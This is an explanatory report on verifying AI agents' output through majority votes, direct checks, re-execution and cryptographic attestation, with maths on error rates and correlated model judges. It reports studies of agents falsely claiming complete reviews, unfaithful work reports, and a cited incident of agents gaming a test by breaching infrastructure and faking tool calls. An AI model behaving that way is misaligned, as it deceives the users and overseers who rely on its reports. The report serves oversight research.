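# Checking the work of AI agents: majority votes, direct checks and cryptographic verification

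## What it means to check an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or editing a file, and software tools carry them out. When the model treats the task as finished, the agent returns a result and usually a short report of what it did. Checking the agent's work means deciding whether to rely on the result and the report. The verifier is the person, program or AI model that makes this decision.

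Researchers use the word "verification" loosely. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with separate checking components, lists self-criticism, agreement among repeated answers, confidence estimates and formal proof among the word's current meanings. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines it more strictly as "confirmation of truthfulness through the provision of objective evidence". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, calls an outcome verifiable only if evidence from outside the model's own narrative can settle it.

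The example used throughout is a company that pays about 40,000 supplier invoices a year and suspects it has paid some of them twice. It gives an agent read access to its payment records and asks for a list of duplicates. The agent returns 60 pairs of payments and reports that it went through all twelve months, comparing supplier, amount and invoice number. Duplicates are hard to identify from these details. A supplier of cleaning services may bill the same amount every month, so two equal payments can both be legitimate. A clerk may also type "INV-1047" the first time and "1047" the second, so a real duplicate can look like two different invoices.

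### Correctness, provenance and the agent's report

The company can ask whether the result is correct, whether the named model and tools produced it, and whether the agent's account of its work is accurate.

A correct list contains only true duplicates and leaves none out. Checking the 60 listed pairs, however carefully, won't reveal a pair that the agent left out. Auditors have long faced the same problem. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, an auditor looking for omitted items has to sample from a source that contains them. To find unrecorded debts, for instance, an auditor might sample later cash payments instead of the recorded debts.

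Provenance matters because the company may have tested and approved one model while its provider quietly uses another. A provider can save money by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that this partial substitution can't be detected from any single response, and its own statistical test works on batches of 100 to 400. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. It compared their answers with the "fingerprints" of known models, and 45.83% of the endpoints failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match supports a charge of substitution but doesn't prove it. Results from three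 grey-market resellers are also weak evidence about what happens when a company buys directly from the developer.

The accuracy of the agent's report is the easiest of these matters to overlook, because readers tend to treat the report as a record of the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked the tool-call logs to see which files each agent had read. Even under a lenient standard that counted one distinctive line from a file as reading it, the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tangled collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour,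 so the rates describe demanding jobs, not agents in general.

The problem also occurs in everyday programming work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In one case from their wider collection, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because each block of database commands began with a comment, which caused the new code to discard every command.

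Doing well on one of these points is weak evidence of doing well on the others. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and the agents that admitted to partial reading missed the most, at 76.8%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, and agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. In the invoice case, an agent that skipped December but claimed to have checked all twelve months would still produce a perfect list if December contained no duplicates. A cheap substitute model might also produce the same list.

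### Four methods and what each can settle

In a majority vote, several verifiers each judge the agent's list, and the company accepts the verdict that more than half of them give. Votes can also be taken on results, as in *AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for governing groups of agents. It has several services do the same task and requires agreement, for example between two of three, before the result takes effect. Voting checks correctness, but only through the voters' opinions. Verifiers who have the agent's log can also vote on whether its report is accurate. Voting can't establish provenance, because verifiers can approve a list whichever model wrote it. Kadaboina (2026), who proposes *Pramāṇa*, a format for records of checked claims, objects that adding up judgments produces only another judgment and gives an auditor nothing to re-check against a source.

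A direct check tests the output against evidence other than the verifiers' opinions. For the invoices, a short script can look up both payments in each pair, the bank statement can confirm that the money left twice, and the supplier's statement can show whether the supplier issued one invoice or two. Zhu and Cai count database fields, test results and transaction receipts as such evidence. Where a record like this exists, it can settle whether the output is correct. A direct check can also test the agent's report of its work. If the log of database queries has no query for December, the claim about twelve months is false. A direct check does not identify which model the agent used.

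Re-execution means running the same model on the same input again to see whether it produces the reported output. It mainly tests provenance. If the named model produces the same 60 pairs from the same records, that supports the provider's claim. A match does not show that the pairs are correct, because a model that missed "1047" the first time may well miss it again. A mismatch does not prove fraud either, since Kadaboina points out that commercially hosted models do not return identical text every time, even with the randomness setting at zero.

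Cryptographic proofs and attestations address provenance more directly. A proof of inference shows mathematically that a particular model, fixed in advance, produced a given output from a given input. An attestation is a signed statement, usually from hardware, about which software ran. A signed record that includes the agent's tool calls also helps in judging the agent's report. Neither method shows whether the supplier really sent two invoices. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for AI agents that operate through the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry for recording checks by independent validators. Its examples are re-running the job, cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and trusted judges. Anyone who relies on such a record needs to know which kind of check it was, because a judge's approval and a cryptographic proof establish different things.

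The ideas are much older than AI agents. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the jury theorem, which says that if independent voters are each right more often than wrong, their majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Redundant computation was already in use in the 1760s, when the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne had two people separately calculate the tables of the British Nautical Almanac and a third compare their figures. In the 1950s John von Neumann applied majority voting to machines, to get reliable behaviour out of unreliable parts. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease extended fault-tolerant computing by analysing components that send false or conflicting messages.

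### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or reject a right one, which is a false rejection. If the company accepts a false pair, it demands a refund from a supplier that owes nothing, and if it rejects a true one, it loses the money or pays someone to look again. Auditors call these errors incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection, and the PCAOB treats them unequally. An incorrect rejection only makes the audit less efficient, because the extra work that follows ordinarily leads to the right conclusion. An incorrect acceptance undermines the audit itself, because nothing prompts anyone to look further.

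The two error rates do not by themselves say how far to trust a verdict. That depends also on how many of the outputs were wrong to begin with. Take 1,000 reported pairs, collected over many runs, and a verifier that accepts 90% of the true pairs and 20% of the false ones:

| False pairs among the 1,000 | Accepted (true / false) | False share of accepted pairs | Rejected (true / false) | False share of rejected pairs |
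|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 882 / 4 | 0.5% | 98 / 16 | 14% |
| 100 | 810 / 20 | 2.4% | 90 / 80 | 47% |
| 500 | 450 / 100 | 18% | 50 / 400 | 89% |

Every row uses the same verifier. With a careful agent (top row), acceptances are almost always right, but six in seven rejections are mistakes. With a careless agent (bottom row), nearly one in five accepted pairs is false.

*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how checks combine, has the general formula. Let $p$ be the share of right outputs before the check and $r$ the share of right outputs among those accepted. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which the verifier accepts right outputs and $\alpha$ its false-acceptance rate. Then

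$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Each side gives the odds, meaning the number of right outputs per wrong one. In the table, $\beta/\alpha$ is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the check raises the odds in the middle row from 9:1 to 40.5:1. A single check can never improve the odds by more than a factor of $\beta/\alpha$.

When errors are rare, most of a checker's flags can be false alarms, as citation checking shows. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on genuine and fabricated references. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the genuine ones, the lowest such rate among the twelve models that worked without tools. If 2% of the references submitted to a conference were fabricated, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the fabricated references but wrongly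 flagged 16.1% of the genuine ones, so at the same 2% only about one in ten of its flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that every flag needs human review, and that the rate of false alarms decides whether a verifier is worth deploying.

In published error rates, "false positive" can have opposite meanings. In *HALLMARK* it means flagging a genuine reference, which is a false rejection. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers used in training language models, it means accepting a wrong answer. One model-based verifier in that survey had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. If these are the shares of wrong answers it accepted and right answers it rejected, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 2.5, which turns even odds into a 71% chance.

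Model-based verifiers tend to be biased towards accepting solutions, according to the survey, though some are biased towards rejecting them. Programs that models write to check solutions can be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing such programs for agent tasks. The programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones.

The odds formula assumes that, for outputs that are equally right or equally wrong, the verifier's errors are unrelated to the agent's. This matters in practice because an agent's false pairs are seldom random. They looked like duplicates to the agent, and they will also look like duplicates to a verifier that reasons in the same way. The verifier's false-acceptance rate on those pairs can therefore be well above the rate measured on a general test set.

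### Who pays the verifier, which model it runs on, what it sees

A verifier can be independent of the agent it checks because a different party employs and pays it, because it runs on a different model, or because it sees different evidence. It is therefore important to know which of these "independent" refers to before relying on the label.

Discussions of independence traditionally focus on who employs and pays the checker. ISO/IEC distinguishes checks by the provider (first party), by a buyer or user (second party), and by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user (third party). An outside consultant who works under the provider's control still counts as first party. According to NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which covers the agency's programme of independent software checks, financial independence requires a budget outside the development organisation, and managerial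 independence requires that the checkers choose what to examine, by which techniques and on what schedule. If the vendor of the invoice agent picks the 20 pairs that an outside auditor sees, the auditor has lost much of that managerial independence, regardless of the contract terms.

In this report, a verifier is third-party if neither the agent's operator nor anyone who gains from acceptance chooses or runs it. A recovery firm that takes a percentage of every refund would not qualify, even if it were a separate business, because it earns more when the company accepts more pairs.

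An agent and its verifier can use the same model even when unconnected firms run them. Zhu and Cai note that copies of one model under different role names do not automatically supply independent evidence. Shared training data, prompts and sources make their errors coincide. If the agent's model treats "INV-1047" and "1047" as different invoices, a verifier on the same model is likely to do so as well.

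In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that inspects both the final state of the files and the log of the agent's actions. In one episode, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replied that it had done so. The saved report put Amazon purchases at $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Nobody could have found this discrepancy from the agent's reply alone.

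When Sanayei and colleagues withheld the log from their verifier, its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 0.15 from 0.96. With the log, the verifier caught 97% of deliberately planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs. A simpler verifier that read only the agent's reply caught 51% and raised false alarms on 68%. When given the full log, it caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%, so access to the log explains much of the gap between the two verifiers but not all of it. The developers tested their own system, and only on the work of one agent model.

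A log helps only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which agents trying to game a test broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. Even honest verifiers may all rely on one flawed document without anyone noticing. *RAILS* (2026), a protocol for settling transactions between agents, therefore has each verifier declare which evidence it used, but it must assume that the declarations are true.

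New evidence can partly make up for a check's lack of independence in other respects. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how the coding agent Cursor writes code for a screen, runs it, and inspects a screenshot of the result. The same model does the work and the check, but Meiklejohn considers this much stronger than having the model re-read its own code, because an error in the code can be obvious in the screenshot.

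A third-party verifier may therefore be independent only in who employs it. Suppose the company's audit committee hires an outside firm for a flat fee, and the firm pastes the agent's report into the same model that the agent runs on and asks whether the 60 pairs look right. If the agent skipped December, the report won't show it, and the model is likely to accept reasoning that resembles its own. A clerk in the company's own accounts department with the December bank statement open would be much more likely to find the missing duplicates, despite not being a third party.

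## How a majority vote combines several verdicts

If one verifier can be wrong about a pair of payments, the company can ask several and go by the majority. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which the majority is more reliable than a single voter. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets them out, there are two possible verdicts, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance $q$ of choosing it, and $q$ is above one half. The voters' errors are also independent, so learning that one voter is wrong makes it no likelier that another is. For an odd number of voters $n$, the chance that the majority is right is

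$$M_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. If three voters are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 51.2% and the chance that exactly two are right is 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
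|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

If each voter is right less than half the time, a majority vote is right less often than a single voter, and adding more voters makes it worse. Two voters added to an odd-sized panel can change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by one vote. They correct such a majority if it is wrong and both of them are right, and they overturn it if it is right and both of them are wrong. The chances of these two events are in the ratio $q$ to $1-q$, where $q$ is each voter's chance of being right, so the added voters help when $q$ is above one half and do harm when it is below.

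### What "better than chance" requires

A majority vote reduces both false acceptances and false rejections only if each verifier accepts right outputs more than half the time and wrong outputs less than half the time. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If 90% of the reported pairs are true, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote among a thousand copies of it will still accept everything. The web note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* uses this example to argue for looking at right and wrong outputs separately. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) states the requirement for wrong outputs for a panel made by calling one model judge repeatedly, and assumes that the calls err independently.

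Real judges can fail to meet that requirement. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used published verdicts from eight language models on answers to mathematics problems. One judge picked at random accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, and the majority of nine such picks accepted 53.4%. Acceptance of right answers also rose, from 93.1% to 95.5%, so voting mostly made the panel more lenient. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, replacing one pick with the majority of nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The voting rule was the same for both sets, but on the mathematics problems a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

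An average can hide this kind of split. Suppose verifiers are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which look like duplicates but aren't, such as the cleaning supplier's equal monthly bills. Their average accuracy is 80%. If verifiers were right 80% of the time on every pair, a majority of nine voting independently would be right 98.0% of the time. Here it is right only 80.4% of the time, because it gets nearly all the easy pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. *Jury Theorems* describes a general version of this result, in which the majority of a very large panel is right about as often as the evidence points to the correct answer.

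Verifiers that are kept apart can still make the same mistake, because one flawed document can mislead them all. Similarly, jurors who vote in secret cannot influence one another's votes, but they have heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead every juror.

### Choosing the quorum

A majority is only one possible quorum. Suppose five independent verifiers each object to a wrong output 80% of the time and to a right one 10% of the time, the same rates as the single verifier in the earlier table of 1,000 pairs.

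| Objections needed to reject | Acceptances needed to accept | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Share of right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 | 4 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1 | 33% | 0.001% |

A stricter quorum lets through fewer wrong outputs but rejects more right ones, so the best quorum depends on what each error costs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs are false. Raising the quorum from three acceptances to four would avoid about five false acceptances but wrongly reject about 66 more true pairs. That is worth doing only if demanding a refund from an innocent supplier costs the company at least 13 times as much as missing a real duplicate.

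A higher quorum can also make a panel useful when its verifiers accept wrong outputs too often for a majority vote to work. Suppose nine independent verifiers each accept 90% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones. Their majority accepts 73% of the wrong outputs, which is worse than asking one verifier. If the company requires seven acceptances instead, the panel accepts 23% of the wrong outputs and still accepts 95% of the right ones. In principle, this works for any gap between the two acceptance rates, as long as the quorum, as a share of the panel, lies between them and there are enough independent verifiers. The number of verifiers needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 10 percentage points requires about 25 times as many as a gap of 50.

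The gains were much smaller when Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tried different quorums on real verdicts. They had 14 language models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with human labels for feedback from six of those other models. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A simple majority caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback once four judges objected raised this to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. By the odds formula, acceptance under this stricter rule multiplies the odds that feedback is valid by only about 1.4. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled examples to find that four worked best, so a company can't simply copy that number.

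A quorum rule also needs a way to handle verifiers that give no usable verdict. About a tenth of the verdicts in that experiment were missing at first. Requiring ten acceptances out of 14 did slightly worse than rejecting an output after a few objections, because the ten-acceptance rule counted every missing verdict against the output.

Recording only that an output was accepted loses the information in the vote count. In the five-verifier example, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is right by 4.5, as it did for the single verifier, and each objection divides them by 8. A 5–0 vote therefore multiplies the odds by about 1,845 and a 3–2 acceptance by only 1.4, although both pass under majority rule. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found that close votes were less reliable on a panel of seven models judging computer code. The false-rejection rate was 7.5% on clear votes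 and 33.7% on close ones, and the false-acceptance rate rose from 39.1% to 53.6%. The company could reasonably send its 3–2 pairs to a clerk. It should not treat a 5–0 vote as near-certain, because the factor of 1,845 holds only if the verifiers are independent.

### Voting on answers instead of verdicts

The company could have five agents search the payment records separately and compare their lists, instead of having verifiers judge one submitted list. This requires five full searches, but it can reveal omissions, which a vote on the 60 reported pairs cannot. A pair that is missing from one agent's list but appears in the other four is a likely omission.

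Voting on language models' answers goes back to self-consistency, a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The user prompts a single model to write out its reasoning before answering, then draws many solutions to the same question, with enough randomness that the reasoning varies. A program discards the reasoning and keeps the most frequent final answer. Wang and colleagues expected correct reasoning to converge on one answer more often than mistakes do. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The accuracy of UL2, a much weaker model, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%.

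When verifiers can only vote "accept" or "reject", all the mistaken ones vote for the same option. If they give numerical answers instead, mistaken votes can be split among many wrong answers, and the right answer can win with well under half the votes. This is plurality voting, where the most common answer wins even without a majority. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a version of Condorcet's theorem for it in 2001. If voters are independent and all have the same probability of giving each answer, and the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one, the plurality of a very large group is almost certainly right.

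*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are split evenly among seven values, about 30 of 100 samples will give the right answer and about ten will give each wrong one. But if 40% of the samples make the same mistake, the vote will pick that mistake, and adding samples only makes this outcome more certain. The guide says that accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, with little gain after about 40 samples. That can't hold for every question, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists lower accuracy on hard tasks among the known limitations of majority voting.

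A plurality rule always produces a winner unless there is a tie, even when few voters agree. The alternative is to give no answer unless enough voters agree. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025), 50 copies of a Llama 3 model answered multiplication questions without showing their work. As the required level of agreement increased, the share of given answers that were correct rose from 0.61 to 0.88. A stricter threshold cannot increase the total number of correct answers, because it only withholds answers. For the invoices, withholding answers is useful if someone reviews the withheld cases.

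Majority voting assumes that a program can tell when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues used a program that extracted whatever followed the words "The answer is", and noted that free-form text would need some measure of whether two answers agree. Lists of duplicates fall between these two cases. If five agents each find any given true pair 95% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, a single list has only about a 5% chance of containing all 60 true pairs, so a vote on whole lists would rarely find two that match. The company has to vote pair by pair. Even then, one agent may identify a pair by payment numbers and another by "INV-1047" and "1047", and a program that fails to match them will count two findings with one vote each.

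In Jain and colleagues' code-feedback experiment, some verdicts were missing because the program could not match a judge's comment to the original item. They standardised the labels and matched items by approximate wording and line number, which cut missing verdicts from 9.7% to 3.5%. They were using the majority vote to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the repair reduced their largest error from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8 with the same voters and voting rule.

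### Remaking the output until it passes

When a panel rejects an output, the agent can try again. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) turns this into a procedure, which their 2026 version calls repeated checking with regeneration. A model produces an output and $n$ checkers judge it separately. If fewer than $k$ approve, the model produces a new output, and this repeats until an output gets at least $k$ approvals. Unlike self-consistency, the procedure does not require good outputs to resemble one another, so it can handle free-form text. The checkers only need to be more likely to approve good outputs than bad ones.

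The odds formula gives the quality of what comes out, with the panel's acceptance rates in place of a single verifier's. If an attempt costs 1, a check costs $c$ and the panel accepts a share $s$ of all attempts, the average cost per accepted output is

$$\frac{1 + nc}{s}$$

In the main test in the 2026 version, Watts and Sokol had GPT-4o-mini solve a short algebra problem and then had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer. The model then gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers were copies of the same model, but they saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's insistence. Each approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of one unchecked attempt. Watts and Sokol say that an answer needed four approvals to be accepted, but their predictions and results fit their formula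 only if three were enough. With four, the formula predicts that about 4% of accepted answers would be wrong, at nearly nine times the cost of one unchecked attempt.

Watts and Sokol also extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion, at 50 or 109 times the base cost depending on the estimation method. They assume that the output most likely to win approval is a good one, but acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when there are too many possible outputs to list. If the checkers are more likely to approve one wrong answer than any right answer, stricter quorums will select for that wrong answer.

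Regeneration has a further cost, because every new attempt gives the verifiers another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent cannot do a task at all and a verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs. One attempt has a 20% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. When the agent sometimes succeeds, Iyengar's formula for repeated attempts leads to the chance that the process ends with a wrong output:

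$$W_N = (1-r)\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the maximum number of attempts, $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, and $r$ is the share of accepted outputs that are right. For a given task, allowing more attempts makes it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but it doesn't change $r$.

When tasks vary in difficulty, allowing more attempts raises the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose an agent reconciles supplier accounts, and gets each of 100 tidy accounts right 90% of the time and each of 100 messy ones right 5% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. With one attempt per account, about 20% of the accepted results are wrong. If the agent can try up to ten times, stopping when the verifier accepts a result, the number of correctly reconciled accounts rises from about 86 to 115, but 40% of the accepted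 results are wrong. This is because the tidy accounts pass early, so nearly all the results accepted later come from messy ones.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, and had human experts re-examine the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Two model judges given the same task marked only 24% and 13% of the solutions in the last group wrong.

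Stroebl and colleagues studied how many times a model should retry a problem when the check on its answers is imperfect. They let models retry programming problems until a program passed a limited set of tests, then ran more thorough tests to find the programs that had passed wrongly. Even if computing time was free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer once they counted the harm from accepting a wrong program. For weak models it could be zero, if that harm was greater than the benefit of a right program. Retrying is safe with a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof, but a panel of models can accept a wrong answer. The company should therefore ask how many earlier versions its verifiers rejected, since a list that passed on the eighth attempt deserves less confidence than one that passed on the first.

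## How many independent votes a panel of models contains

Most of the panel calculations so far assume that verifiers err independently, so nine verifiers supply nine separate pieces of evidence about each pair of payments. But language models tend to be wrong about the same items, so a panel of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent verifiers would. A formula from survey statistics gives the smaller number of independent votes that would provide as much evidence as the panel.

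### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

The error correlation between two verifiers, written $\phi$, compares how often both are wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $e_{12}$ of the items, then

$$\phi = \frac{e_{12} - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1 e_2\,(1-e_1)(1-e_2)}}$$

$\phi$ is 0 when verifiers err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. Two verifiers that each misjudge 20% of the pairs would both be wrong on 4% of them if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on the same 10%, $\phi$ is $(0.10 - 0.04)/(0.20 \times 0.80)$, or 0.375.

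In a larger panel, the share of wrong votes varies from item to item. If it averages 20% and stays close to 20% on every item, wrong votes almost never form a majority. If it is always either 0 or 100%, the majority is wrong as often as a single verifier. For $k$ verifiers with the same error rate $e$ and a mean pairwise correlation $\phi$, the variance of this share is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\phi\bigr]$$

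For $m$ independent verifiers it would be $e(1-e)/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} = \frac{1}{\phi + (1-\phi)/k}$$

Leslie Kish used the same formula in survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household give less information than ten interviews in different households. In the right-hand form, adding verifiers shrinks $(1-\phi)/k$ towards zero but leaves $\phi$ unchanged, so if the correlation is positive, $m$ cannot exceed $1/\phi$ however large the panel is.

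| Mean error correlation | 3 verifiers | 9 verifiers | 100 verifiers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Panels with the same effective number of votes can differ in how accurate their majority is. For example, three verifiers might each err on 20% of the pairs, with any two of them both wrong on 10%. If all three are wrong on the same 10%, and their other errors never coincide, the majority is wrong on 10% of the pairs. If each two verifiers are instead wrong together on a different 10%, and the third is right there, the majority is wrong on 30%. The correlation is 0.375 and the effective number of votes is 1.7 in both cases. A company that has labelled examples should therefore measure the panel's accuracy as well as its correlation.

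### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "The supplier sent two invoices in March" neither implies nor contradicts "The company paid the supplier twice". Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets with 100 human labels per item, and treated the most common label as correct. The third dataset, AlphaNLI, instead asks which of two hypotheses is more plausible.

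| | MNLI (main set) | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.56 independent votes. Five of the nine judges provided 1.96 on average. Six of the nine lowered the full panel's accuracy on the main set, and removing any one of them raised it by up to 1.3 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456.

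Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would have been if the judges had voted independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the main set and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), whereas independent judges would have been right about 99.98% of the time. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where any judge dissented. If a panel of this kind voted 9–0 that two payments were duplicates, the company would have good evidence of a duplicate, but much weaker evidence than the odds of thousands to one that independence implies.

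Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error patterns from the votes alone, lowered accuracy on the main set to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised it to 72.2%. Across the three datasets and a further test on preferences between chatbot answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on the preference test, but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI. Using only the best judge often worked better than any of these methods, but identifying that judge also requires labelled examples.

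The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The answer counted as correct is also only the label that most people chose. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%) of the main set, but on 22 of those no label had won half of the human votes, so some of the panel's errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity can't explain everything, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

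Asking one model repeatedly gives even fewer independent votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt and found that ten repeated ratings of the same answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Shared errors across hundreds of models

The same pattern appears in collections much larger than Kohli's small panel. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Each leaderboard had more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options,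 they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

These percentages take into account which wrong answer the models give, whereas $\phi$ records only whether two models fail on the same items. This matters for plurality votes, which work best when mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. The random baseline overstates that spread, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

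More accurate models had more similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. But in the Hugging Face data, the same gain in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6.

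Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure of similarity. It uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so shared ownership could not explain why similarity rose with accuracy.

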